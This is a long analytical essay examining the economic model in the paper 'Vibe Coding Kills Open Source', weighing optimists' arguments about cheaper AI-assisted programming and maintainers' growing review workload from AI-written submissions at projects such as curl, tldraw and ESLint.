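The numbers of packages developed and shared fall in every row. The number shared depends only on the reward and the sharing cost, so θ has no effect on it. Entry also falls at any permitted value of θ, as long as AI-mediated users bring no reward. Quality and welfare do not fall in every row. At θ = 1.2, users have 70% fewer packages to choose from but are 25% better off, because AI makes each package nearly three times as useful.

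A shrinking supply of packages would therefore not by itself show that users are worse off. The same 70% adoption also fits every row. AI could be only slightly better than direct use, with people switching easily, or about twice as good, with people switching reluctantly. Koren and colleagues treat rapid adoption as a sign that θ is high, but acknowledge that a high ζ could also explain it and that researchers need to distinguish the two. The opposing case centers on whether θ exceeds σ.

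### From the theorem to the title

Under Theorem 3, if maintainers receive rewards only from direct users and θ exceeds σ, more AI-mediated use means fewer packages, lower average quality and lower user welfare. The paper's abstract includes the condition about rewards, as does its conclusion that open source "cannot survive widespread AI adoption". Learner quoted that conclusion together with the condition.

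The title, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, makes an unconditional claim. In an interview on Practical AI, Koren defended it by saying that "it's not click bait if it's true", and that he and his co-authors had discussed every word. He later called it "a little bit alarmist", and pointed to software's need for maintenance. That need is a good reason to worry about losing maintainers, but it does not show how many of them depend on direct users for their reward.

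Even if both assumptions hold, "kills" describes only what happens as AI-mediated use approaches 100%. At v = 0.7, 30% of shared packages remain. The theorem also compares only an equilibrium before AI with one after it, so it cannot show how many years the change would take. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* nevertheless opened by reporting that vibe coding was already killing open source and that this was "happening faster than anyone predicted".

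Koren described the likely outcome more mildly in remarks to The Register, which PC Gamer's *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper* quoted in January 2026. He said that high-quality projects "can still thrive" and that large ones would not disappear overnight. He expected promising new projects to find it harder to get started, and some maintainers of marginally successful ones to give up.

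The model supports part of this description. Good packages that remain keep their reward in the long run, and marginal ones are the first to disappear if the reward drops suddenly. The difficulty of getting started is Koren's own judgement. In the model, a new package immediately attracts as many users as its quality warrants, so being unknown is never a disadvantage. If AI agents tend to recommend packages that are already popular, newcomers could fare worse than the model predicts.

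The effect also depends heavily on how much reward an AI-mediated user brings. The paper calls the fraction lost, relative to a direct user, the vibe discount, ρ, which is 1 under Assumption 3. Koren and colleagues state in their conclusion that quality declines when ρ exceeds σ/θ, or 0.5 at the preferred values. That threshold is exact only at the start of adoption. At v = 0.7, quality and welfare fall if ρ is above about 0.65, so users avoid a loss if each AI-mediated user brings at least about 35% of the reward a direct user brings. At that threshold, the number of shared packages would still be 45% lower. Keeping entry at its old level would require much more reward per AI-mediated user, as the paper's Theorem 4 on alternative payment shows.

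### Limitations that the authors acknowledge

The model's most important omission is a separate enterprise sector. A company that sells software to many clients can charge for access directly, through licences or subscriptions, whereas the model's typical user is a programmer building a solution for one purpose. Koren and colleagues cite Grand View Research's estimate that large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022. That figure measures spending on services, not how much money reaches maintainers, but it suggests that a substantial part of the business around open source may not depend on individual programmers visiting a project's website, contrary to Assumption 3.

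Koren et al. also recognize that AI could affect infrastructure that few users see differently from applications with many visible users, leaving some packages better off even if overall welfare falls. An infrastructure package that never had many visitors has little direct contact with users to lose, while an application whose maintainer sells an add-on through the documentation has much more. Because v is the same for every package, the model can give only an average for the two.

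The model also treats each package as the work of one developer. The authors say that larger teams would soften the negative effects only marginally, but give no calculation to support this. Teams could matter in ways the model cannot represent. For example, a project might survive if one member loses interest and another takes over, or it might decline because fewer users become contributors.

The model omits some effects that could make the outcome worse. In the model, packages benefit one another only by making development cheaper. Real packages may also become more valuable as more people use them, for instance because users help one another and write extensions. Koren and colleagues note that adding such network effects could speed up the decline. They also note that AI may overlook parts of a large package because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. Users who rely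 on AI would then get less functionality from the package than people who use it directly, whereas the model assumes both get the same.

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" also says that researchers still need to estimate θ and β, the software share. The result is more sensitive to θ. Doubling β from 1/3 to 2/3 increases the fall in welfare at v = 0.7 only from 36% to 40%, whereas lowering θ from 3 to 1.5 eliminates it.

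## The opposing case that cheaper programming outweighs lost rewards

In the paper's model, AI makes existing packages more useful, but building a new one takes as much human work as before. Programmers who use AI agents often report that it now takes much less. If they are right, developers might keep building packages even though each user rewards them less.

Most of the numbers here are again calculated from the paper's equations at its preferred values, with 70% of users going through AI unless another share is given.

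### What the optimists argue

An agent can now do most of the work of making a small package. The programmer Armin Ronacher designed a Python library that reads badly formed XML, a text format for structured data, and left almost everything else to Anthropic's Claude. According to Simon Willison, who writes about programming with AI, Claude wrote about 1,100 lines of code and 1,000 lines of tests. It also prepared the library for publication, drafted the documentation and designed a logo. Willison has told agents to translate whole open-source projects into another programming language and make sure the tests still pass. In *My answers to the questions I posed about porting open source code*, he called the method "astonishingly effective". In *AI and AGPL licensing* (2026), a developer reports being more productive after two months with agents, but only in some circumstances and with careful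 supervision.

Another argument is that not everyone writes open source to make money. Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, replies to Koren and colleagues that economists mistake open source for a business model and "Devs know better". He accepts that companies that advertise a paid product in their documentation are in real trouble. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, separates people who publish code to build a company from those who want to look like contributors and those who do it "for the love of the game". An agent that can rebuild a project in a week is mainly a problem for those building companies.

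Even there, Bleasel thinks a project's value never came from its code. Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, although it had no revenue and anyone could copy it for free. Bleasel concludes that Anthropic paid for the people who made it.

Some optimists also expect certain packages to disappear without much loss. In *The fate of "small" open source*, Nolan Lawson (2025) describes blob-util, his collection of short JavaScript functions for handling raw data, which still gets more than 5 million downloads a week. When he asked Claude for one of these functions, it produced something close to his own version, and he concluded that the era of such small, low-value libraries was over. In *Small npm packages are mostly dead* (2026), a developer reports no longer installing most of these packages, and puts the limit at roughly 500 lines of single-purpose code. Huntley, in an essay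 quoted in Conffab's *what is the point of libraries now that you can just generate*, argues that if a package is common enough to have a trusted version on npm, a model has seen enough similar code to write it. He makes exceptions for projects such as the video software FFmpeg, which gain from having many users.

*Will AI make package managers redundant* (2026) objects that generated code still has to handle encryption, data formats and the world's alphabets. Packages exist largely because these jobs are hard to get right. Lawson also thinks plenty of open source is still worth writing, especially projects that are bigger, more inventive or on subjects that models have little knowledge of.

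### Which of these arguments the model can represent

The model can represent cheaper programming as a fall in the labour cost, κ. Help with documentation and publishing would instead lower the sharing cost, τ.

Maintainers who work for enjoyment fit the model less well, because a maintainer's reward in the model always depends on the number of users. Enjoyment that does not depend on users would in effect lower the cost of building or sharing. If people enjoyed sharing enough to offset its whole cost, they would share everything they built, and the paper's formula for the number of shared packages would no longer apply.

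Even an unpaid motive can depend on direct users. Lawson wanted to teach people JavaScript, so he gave blob-util a whimsical tutorial starring Kirby, a Nintendo character. He says he doesn't much care about the download count, but he thinks something is lost when people get the function from Claude and never read the tutorial. His case fits the paper's mechanism even though no money is involved. AI may also make the work less fun, since the developer in *AI and AGPL licensing* feels more distant from the act of coding.

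Career motives may adapt to AI instead of disappearing. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, studied developers who worked on the open-source projects of US public companies before and after GitHub launched its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2022. Ye compared the quarter of developers whose programming languages gained most from AI with everyone else. Developers in that quarter were no more or less likely to start new projects, but the projects led by juniors among them were more novel than those led by seniors. Juniors with more innovative work also tended to move up when they changed employers. Ye's explanation is that AI makes ordinary code weaker evidence of talent, so people with a reputation to build turn to work that AI helps with less. This is encouraging for the supply of new ideas, though the study covers company employees using an early tool and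 provides little evidence about hobbyists or agents.

The model does not include code generated on demand. Suppose we add that option and half of all users choose it. If 70% of the others use packages through AI, maintainers' total reward falls to 15% of its original level. In the running example, developers would share 15 packages instead of 100.

Users would be harmed less than this apparent collapse in the count suggests. People who generate their own code prefer it to the packages on offer, so they would hardly notice if blob-util vanished. The losses would fall on people who still needed a package that nobody had released, and on anyone whose generated code failed in a way that a well-tested package would not.

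### What cheaper labour does in the model

Labour has twice the weight of existing software in the development cost, so a labour saving would have a much larger effect than an equal gain in the usefulness of packages.

A 1% fall in κ raises the number of packages developed by 0.75% and user welfare by 0.25%. Under Theorem 3, the number developed falls to 0.3^1.125 of its original level. To cancel this fall, κ must satisfy

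κ^(−0.75) × 0.3^1.125 = 1

where κ is measured relative to its level before AI. The solution is 0.3^1.5, or 0.164. Labour must become 84% cheaper, so that one hour of work achieves what used to take about six.

The same saving also restores user welfare:

κ^(−0.25) × 0.3^0.375 = 1

The saving needed to restore entry matches the saving needed to restore welfare only because of the paper's preferred parameter values. If θ were 4 instead of 3, an 84% saving would still restore entry, but restoring welfare would take a 90% saving.

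| Output per hour of labour | Fall in κ | Packages developed | Shared packages | Average quality | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | −74% | −70% | −5% | −36% |
| 2 times | 50% | −57% | −70% | +13% | −24% |
| 6.1 times | 84% | 0 | −70% | +49% | 0 |
| 10 times | 90% | +45% | −70% | +69% | +13% |

The number of shared packages does not recover in any row, because cheaper programming changes neither the total reward nor the sharing cost. In the running example, once labour is six times as productive, each package costs 0.15 to build instead of 0.50, and developers again build 1,000. But the total reward is still 300, which supports only 30 releases. Users get the best 30 of the 1,000 packages instead of the best 100, but the higher quality and AI's greater convenience together exactly make up for the lost variety.

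So the optimists can be right about users even if the paper is right about the number of shared packages, but only if the extra packages are as likely to be excellent as the ones people used to write by hand. If cheap programming mostly adds careless copies of existing ideas, choosing the best 30 of 1,000 will not raise quality by 49%.

The saving users need to offset the lost rewards also grows quickly as more of them switch to AI. At the preferred values, labour must become (1 − v)^(−1.5) times as productive, where v is the share of use that is AI-mediated. The required multiple is 2.8 at a 50% share, 6.1 at 70% and 32 at 90%. Better AI makes programming cheaper but also draws more users away from direct contact, so the optimists' case holds only if the actual saving stays above the required one.

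### Where the parameter values come from

Koren and colleagues took the model's parameter values from outside studies and data on GitHub projects. Some of these choices matter more to the optimists' case than to the paper's own result.

They based the software share, β, on estimates of how much labour and software contribute to firms' output. In information and communications firms, a 1% increase in labour raised output by 0.6% to 0.7%, while a 1% increase in software and other intangible assets raised it by 0.03% to 0.36%. The authors took software's contribution to be about half of labour's, which gives β = 1/3. They also tried 2/3, because roughly two-thirds of developers' effort goes into implementing and optimizing code, where open-source packages are most useful. Doubling β barely changes the paper's prediction, but it greatly increases the productivity gain needed to restore entry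 and welfare. Labour would then account for only a third of the development cost and would have to become 37 times as productive.

There is no direct estimate of package substitutability, σ. The authors take a value of about 1.5 from Clements and Ohashi (2005), who measured how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles in the United States from 1994 to 2002. They suspect that software packages are harder to substitute for one another than games, so they regard 1.5 as an upper bound. A lower σ would increase the predicted loss. At σ = 1.2, with γ adjusted to fit the same GitHub data, user welfare would fall by 50% instead of 36%.

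If people can generate code to replace a missing package, variety in packages is worth less than variety in console games, which players could not write for themselves.

The quality tail, γ, comes from the stars GitHub users give projects. In the model, the number of users per package follows a Pareto distribution with exponent γ/σ. The authors ranked projects by stars and estimated this exponent from the slope of rank against star count.

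| Projects included | Slope | Implied γ if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.08 | 1.6 |
| Top 75% | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| Top 50% | 1.80 | 2.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.24 | 3.4 |
| Top 5% | 2.07 | 3.1 |

The paper's value of 3 corresponds to a slope of 2, close to the slopes for the most successful projects. Its note to these results wrongly describes the steeper slopes at the top as a sign of stronger concentration among the most-starred projects. A steeper slope means a thinner tail, so extreme successes are less common than the slope for all projects would suggest. For example, a project with ten times as many stars is ten times as rare with a slope of 1, but a hundred times as rare with a slope of 2.

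Using the top of the ranking is defensible, because the packages shared in the model have also been through a selection. But the choice affects the optimists' case. Using the slope for all projects raises the predicted welfare loss only slightly, from 36% to 40%, while labour would need to become just 2.7 times as productive to reverse it, instead of 6.1 times. The required gain is smaller because that slope makes outstanding packages more common, so building more packages is a better way of finding one.

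### How θ depends on the gain from AI

Mode substitutability, θ, matters most to the paper's own result, because users lose only if it exceeds σ. Koren and colleagues inferred it from how many people use AI and how much they gain. Rearranging the formula for the productivity multiplier u gives

θ = −ln(1 − v) / ln(u)

For a given share of AI users, a larger gain therefore means a lower θ.

Koren and colleagues took the gain from experiments by Peng and colleagues (2023) and Cui and colleagues (2025), which found that AI assistance raised programmers' productivity by between 26% and 56%. They say that these gains and "observed adoption shares" imply a θ of about 2.8, but the calibration section does not give the share. A θ of 2.8 would require an adoption share between 48% and 71%.

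The next table shows the formula's results for different combinations. In the model, θ must be above 1, so the combinations marked "1 or below" cannot occur. If AI were that useful, more people in the model would already have switched.

| AI-mediated share (v) | Gain of 26% | Gain of 56% | Twofold gain | Fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 1 or below | 1 or below | 1 or below |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1 or below | 1 or below |
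| 70% | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1 or below |
| 90% | 10.0 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

In the bottom right-hand corner, 90% of users have switched and software is five times as useful to them. This gives a θ of 1.43, just below σ. Users end up about 9% better off than before AI, although developers share 90% fewer packages.

A twofold gain would not be enough at 90% adoption. The break-even gain is (1 − v)^(−1/σ), which is 2.2 times at 70% adoption and 4.6 times at 90%. Whether users lose therefore depends on how much AI helps its adopters. The experiments behind the paper's estimate tested tools that are now several generations old.

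Their measurements also only partly match u. A programmer who finishes sooner may have found existing packages easier to use, or may have spent less time writing new code. The paper assigns the whole gain to the usefulness of packages. Some of it probably belongs in the labour cost, where it would do more to encourage development. Researchers could divide the gain between the two, but they should not count the full gain in both.

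### What programmers write and ship with newer tools

AI's share of code has grown quickly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions in 80 million commits, which are saved changes to a project. By December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 30.1% of functions from contributors in the United States and 24.3% from those in Germany. Koren and colleagues cite a later version of the study, in which AI adoption was associated with only a 3.6% rise in quarterly code contributions.

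Those figures are now dated. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In 2026 he put the share at 75%. None of these shares directly measures v, since a programmer can let AI write the code and still visit the projects it uses.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on what programmers do with newer tools. It combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used which tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. It studies autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside a programmer; and autonomous agents that complete a task without supervision.

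For each developer who adopted a tool, the researchers found another who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. They compared how each pair's activity changed over the next 30 weeks. Their main results are averages for weeks 21 to 30, relative to each developer's activity before adoption.

The last column of the table below is not from their study. It shows the result of entering the combined gain into the model of Koren and colleagues as a rise in labour productivity, with 70% of users going through AI.

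| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a programmer | Autonomous agents | Combined output relative to no AI | User welfare in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times | +30% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times | −11% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times | −18% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times | −20% |
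| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times | −30% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times | −32% |

Lines of code are the only measure with a gain above the sixfold increase that would restore welfare, and they are the weakest measure of useful work because agents tend to write longer code than people do. For commits and every later measure, the labour saving reduces the welfare loss but doesn't eliminate it. The calculation somewhat favours the optimists, because it counts the whole gain as a labour saving in addition to the greater usefulness that the model already includes.

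The choice of measure affects θ just as much. At 70% adoption, the gain in projects gives a θ of 3.0, the paper's preferred value, while the gain in commits gives 1.2, which is low enough for users to benefit. A release count could understate the gain to a programmer building an internal tool, who might never publish a release. But a commit is only a saved change, and tripling the number of commits need not make a tool three times as useful.

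In the model, entry means publishing a new package, which neither of the last two measures counts. A release is often a new version of an existing project, and "projects worked on" includes other people's. To calculate a percentage change in releases, Demirer and colleagues had to exclude anyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adopting the tool. That left out most of the sample, including everyone who published for the first time because AI made it possible. If AI mainly helps newcomers, the 30% figure understates the effect that the optimists' argument relies on.

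The gains also vary with experience. Agents working alongside a programmer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Large percentage gains among occasional programmers may add little to the packages that everyone else depends on.

The study is observational, so some of the effect may come from people adopting AI just as they start a busy period. The researchers tested for this by applying the same method to Docker, a tool without AI that packages software to run on different machines. Commits stayed 23% higher after developers adopted Docker. Some of that increase may be a real productivity gain, so 23% is an upper limit on the bias, much smaller than the 109% effect of agents.

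Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the additional software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. New extensions for the Chrome browser followed a similar pattern.

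The researchers conclude that the new apps did not match users' tastes better either. That conclusion seems too strong, because they also acknowledge that good apps may be getting lost in crowded search results. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that more attempts are already producing many more successes, which is how cheap labour helps users in the model.

### Do people remain essential?

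Koren and colleagues could answer the labour-cost argument by saying that software never replaces all the human work. To support this, their paper cites a survey of experienced developers who use agents but keep control of design and implementation.

The study of shipped code supports this for the tools available up to 2025. To explain why large gains in code led to small gains in releases, Demirer and colleagues modelled programming as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with further effort. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is of little use without extra work to check and assemble it. Their equations imply that if people put no more effort into the later stages, autocomplete would raise releases by about 9% even if it produced unlimited code. That is almost the same as the rise they predict from the 228% increase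 in code that autocomplete actually brought.

This limit is stricter than the one in Koren and colleagues' paper. In their model, development cost can fall without bound as software improves, and they cite research which found that software and labour can substitute for each other. If the estimate of 0.25 is closer to the truth, better coding tools alone will help less than their model suggests.

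But development can become much less expensive even if it still needs people. In the calculation where an 84% fall in κ restores entry, labour still accounts for two-thirds of the development cost. People still do work that software can't replace, but they do it in a sixth of the time. The reply therefore succeeds only if the remaining human work is also hard to speed up.

Avery Pennarun, the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, argued in the discussion published as *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026) that AI is at least as good at reviewing code as at producing it. Maintainers could leave the checking to agents and decide only whether a change is something they "want to exist in the world". That decision may take judgement, but it need not take long. Pennarun admitted that few projects had set up automated review consistently when he spoke in May 2026.

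Demirer and colleagues found some movement in this direction. Autonomous agents increased pull requests by more than twice as much as commits, presumably because they can prepare an entire proposal and leave only the review to a person. Among early users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after the company released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. An earlier trial, which the researchers cite, found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers 19% less productive. Because results are changing so fast, a study of people who adopted agents in 2025 cannot rule out a sixfold saving from the models of late 2026, but it does show that a large increase in code is not enough evidence of such a saving.

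Koren also replied that open source needs upkeep, telling 404 Media that nobody can freeze it in its current state and live off it, a remark repeated in SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought*. Generating code on demand does not entirely avoid this problem. Lawson suspects that Claude's version of his function resembled the original because Claude had learned from it, and models may do worse on problems that nobody has yet solved in public. Generated code also has to be repaired when it breaks. An agent may repair a short function cheaply, but a company that generated its own encryption would take on work that it now shares with the package's other users.

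In the model, cheaper programming also does not spread upkeep over more packages. Even if labour were six times as productive, the average shared package would have more than three times as many users as before AI, and the model leaves out any extra work those users create.

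## The view that workload is the greater threat to maintainers

For many maintainers, the extra work of checking AI-written bug reports and code changes is a bigger problem than lost reward.

### Why submissions became cheaper to send than to check

Projects received bad submissions long before AI, but writing one took effort, which Wiles (2026) calls a "natural gating mechanism" in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*. Someone who had spent a weekend on a change probably cared about it, and maintainers could often spot careless work quickly.

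Steve Ruiz found that neither was still true at tldraw, the whiteboard project he closed to outside code in January 2026. In *Stay away from my trash!* (2026), he explains that the AI-written changes looked good and passed the project's tests, and that his team had started accepting some. Then he noticed that the people sending them ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes without signing the required agreement, and had sent dozens of pull requests to other projects.

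Ruiz had made the problem worse himself. When he noticed a fault, he typed a short note and had Anthropic's coding agent expand it into a full report. If the note was too vague, the agent sometimes described a bug that did not exist, and outsiders then had their own agents write fixes for it. His older notes, such as "fix bug in sidebar", had not caused this trouble, because nobody would put hours of work into such a vague request.

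Ruiz still writes code with AI and expects his team to do so. He objects to outside pull requests because, if code is easy to write, a stranger's code may be worth less than the time it takes to review. He still wants bug reports and discussion from outsiders. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that tldraw was still refusing their pull requests in September.

Some people may send such changes to improve their job prospects. GitHub shows contributors' pictures on project pages and charts their activity on their profiles, where recruiters can see it. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026), a maintainer called Neil complains that people can ask Claude to find interesting projects, look for faults and propose fixes, without using the software themselves. He suspects that some do this for their CVs, though he admits that the suspicion is partly cynicism.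 If he is right, the signaling incentive that Lerner and Tirole described now adds to maintainers' work, because AI lets people build a public record of contributions without much skill or effort.

ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, had a similar problem with money. It began paying outside contributors in 2022, at first from a fund of $1,000 a month and later from a tenth of its monthly income. By the end of 2025 it had paid them $51,180, nearly half of it in the final year. Its creator, Nicholas Zakas, announced the end of the programme in ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (November 13, 2026).

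The reason was the work of identifying AI-written code, not cost, and Zakas had considered the growing payments a success. ESLint did not pay for work that AI had mostly done, so the team had to judge how much of each contribution AI had written, which became harder as models improved. Other people searched the monthly payment reports for undeclared AI use and sent Zakas private warnings about particular accounts. By November AI-written pull requests dominated the project, and the team no longer wanted to spend time on these investigations. The team still accepts some AI-written code. Under ESLint's *AI policy*, it considers AI-written pull requests for issues it has already accepted and closes the others without review.

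### When the reports are good

At curl, the worthless reports largely disappeared in 2026, but the workload grew. The project had paid people for finding security flaws since April 2019. Daniel Stenberg ended the payments on January 31, 2026, which he described in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He also moved security reports from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, but that proved to be a mistake. In *curl security moves again* (2026), he announced a return to HackerOne from March 1, still without payments.

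The reports that followed were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that 15–16% of them identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a rate as in 2024. More of the others identified ordinary bugs than before. Almost all the reporters used AI. In a poll he called unscientific, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. In etn.se's *New problem*, he credits better tools, because HackerOne had changed almost nothing and many projects that did not use it were also getting better reports.

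By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all his days on them. He had to verify each claim and judge how serious it was. For a real vulnerability, he also had to write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and draft a public advisory. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

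In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Daniel Stenberg recalls on his blog (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*) that they felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the website. After reports resumed in August, he scheduled a release for October 14 with fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, including the project's first high-severity one in three years.

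These reports don't seem to be the wrong kind of contact, because fixing a real flaw makes curl safer for everyone who uses it, but curl has too few people to handle them. The case also separates the effect of workload from that of lost income fairly well, since paid support contracts let Stenberg and some of his colleagues work on curl full time. A fall in visits to curl's documentation would probably affect them less than it would affect maintainers who find customers that way.

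### How common the problem is

A Linux Foundation survey from October 2026, funded by Red Hat, covered 234 open-source contributors and maintainers (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", and close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, adds that large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers' main worry about AI-assisted work was burnout, while on smaller projects it was code quality.

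These figures are impressions, not counts of pull requests. Zorz describes the category as changes that are low quality or AI-generated, so it may include some good code. The sample was also small, and only some of the respondents came from large projects. Still, the survey is consistent with what curl, tldraw and ESLint have reported, and it suggests that having more people does not protect a project.

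### Fewer apprentices

Reviewing a beginner's code can take longer than writing the change oneself, but it may be worth the time if the beginner stays. At ESLint, newcomers can read the code but not change it directly, so experienced members review their work and prepare it for inclusion. Newcomers who gain experience and commitment may be nominated as committers, who help review other people's work. Zakas says the payment programme introduced many of the current team members to ESLint.

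Ruiz learned in a similar way. One of his first large contributions was a set of new arrowheads for Excalidraw, another drawing tool. The maintainers closed his first pull request and asked him to discuss the idea before writing code. He studied how users would choose an arrowhead, revised the design over several rounds and then wrote a new version, which the maintainers accepted.

If an agent writes the code and also responds to the reviewer's comments, the person who sent it may learn very little, and the maintainer gains no future colleague. Fifteen maintainers who discussed AI at the EuroPython conference in 2026 kept returning to the loss of human connection (Wasser, 2026, *When the Human Disappears*). Most maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved, but more said new contributors now need extra mentoring than said they need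 less.

Limits on submissions can also keep real apprentices out. Under tldraw's current rule, a newcomer could argue for new arrowheads but could not contribute the code for them. Ruiz might answer that little would be lost, because he considers the discussion the important part of his own experience and the final coding almost ceremonial.

There is little evidence so far that fewer contributors are becoming maintainers. Curl 8.22.0, released after the summer break, included work by 43 people, 29 of them new to the project. The number of newcomers is encouraging, but it does not show how many will stay. Zakas also thinks it is too early to tell whether people who contribute through AI will become as dedicated as earlier contributors. The model cannot be used to answer this question, because the developers in it never need successors.

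### Workload as a higher sharing cost

As in the baseline, the model can represent a heavier workload only as a rise in the sharing cost, τ. The results below are calculated from the paper's equations at its preferred parameter values.

The number of shared packages is proportional to π/τ. When 70% of users go through AI, 30% of the original number would remain if τ stayed the same, and 24% if τ rose by 25%. If none of the reward were restored, τ would have to fall by 70% to bring back the original number.

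| Change from the situation before AI | Packages developed | Shared packages | Average quality | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of users go through AI, τ unchanged | −74% | −70% | −5% | −36% |
| 70% of users go through AI, τ up 25% | −75% | −76% | +2% | −41% |
| 70% of users go through AI, τ down 70% | −70% | 0 | −33% | 0 |
| Everyone uses packages directly, τ 3.3 times as high | −14% | −70% | +42% | −36% |

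The last row shows the effect a heavier workload would need to have on its own to match the damage from lost reward. Both causes reduce the number of shared packages by 70%, so that count could not distinguish them, but the number of packages developed could. In the running example, developers who lose reward build 258 packages instead of 1,000, while those with a heavier workload still build 860 but don't share most of them.

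Worthless pull requests alone are unlikely to have such a large effect. If they make up a quarter of the queue and take as long to review as good ones, they add a third to the review work. For this to raise τ by 25%, review would have to account for three-quarters of the sharing cost to begin with. Curl's security work has grown by much more than a third, but few projects are as widely installed or as closely examined.

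The model also puts the burden on the wrong packages. Because τ is the same for every package, an increase drives out those of the lowest quality, while a package of twice the cutoff quality can easily absorb a 25% rise. In practice, review work tends to grow with popularity, and large projects had the heaviest load in the survey.

Workload would be better modeled as a burden that each user adds, which would act like a lower reward per user. Suppose each user creates work worth a tenth of the original reward. If 70% of users go through AI, the reward falls to 30% of its original level, and the workload reduces it to 20%. Developers then share 80% fewer packages than before AI, and user welfare is 53% lower, compared with 36% lower without the workload. The workload takes a third of the remaining reward, so workload and lost reward make each other worse.

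### Can AI do the checking?

Maintainers can use AI too. Three-quarters of those in the Linux Foundation survey use it to vet submissions, usually to summarize a change or look for errors in its logic. Respondents who use AI said it reduces review time by more than 40%. If it reduced the whole of τ by 40%, developers in the model would share 50% of the original number of packages instead of 30%, with 70% of users going through AI in both cases.

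The web-hosting company Vercel has gone further with AI SDK, an open-source package with more than 20 million downloads a week. By late June 2026 the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests, and Vercel used agents to work through the backlog. MacManus writes that agents usually sort the submissions, reproduce bugs, and write and review fixes before a person makes the final decision.

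AI can also improve the software itself. Stenberg said in his February keynote at the FOSDEM conference that AI tools sometimes find flaws that other tools miss (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). In an interview quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he said he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl. He noted in his weekly update, *Daniel's week* (April 11, 2026), that some of the reports curl received in April pointed to unclear documentation.

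But a maintainer who spends 40% less time on each review and receives twice as many submissions still spends 20% more time reviewing. The savings also shrink for difficult work, and about one in five developers in the survey said that AI slows them down on the most complex tasks. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, including Simson Garfinkel and Josiah Dykstra, accept that AI-written code may improve. They still expect the extra volume to need human assessment, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, and curl's experience so far supports them.

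### Different causes, different remedies

Koren and colleagues expect some people to withdraw from open source, and so do the maintainers who complain about workload. Curl, tldraw and ESLint have withdrawn only in part. They have limited outside contact or stopped paying for it, but they still release software, so a count of packages would not show the change.

If workload is the main threat, the obvious remedy is to limit incoming contributions. GitHub now lets maintainers restrict pull requests to collaborators, people who already have permission to change the project's code. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, thinks this helps with volume but not with trust. In the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks, the malicious versions came from developer accounts that other people already trusted. Projects would still need enough reviewers to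 check their own members' work.

Such limits would not bring back the contact that Koren and colleagues want to preserve. Maintainers spend no time on a visit to the documentation but have to attend to every pull request. AI can therefore reduce visits and increase pull requests at the same time, and a project that stops accepting outside code solves only the second problem.

More money could help with both problems if projects spent it on reviewers. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so the project can pay more developers. The maintainers kept supporting paying customers during the July break, which gave other companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

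## Does AI use replace direct contact with maintainers?

The model of Koren and colleagues fixes the number of users, so everyone who uses a package through AI would otherwise have used one directly. Its prediction of decline depends heavily on this assumption. If AI instead attracts people who never used packages before, AI-mediated use can grow very large while maintainers keep all their existing direct contact with users.

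### If AI brings in new users

Suppose 100 people use packages directly and each is worth 10 to maintainers, which gives the total reward of 1,000 in the running example. AI then attracts 233 new users, who all work through agents. The AI-mediated share is 233/333, or 70%, and the average reward per user falls from 10 to 3, as in Theorem 3. But 333 users at an average of 3 still bring in about 1,000, so developers share 100 packages, not the 30 the theorem predicts.

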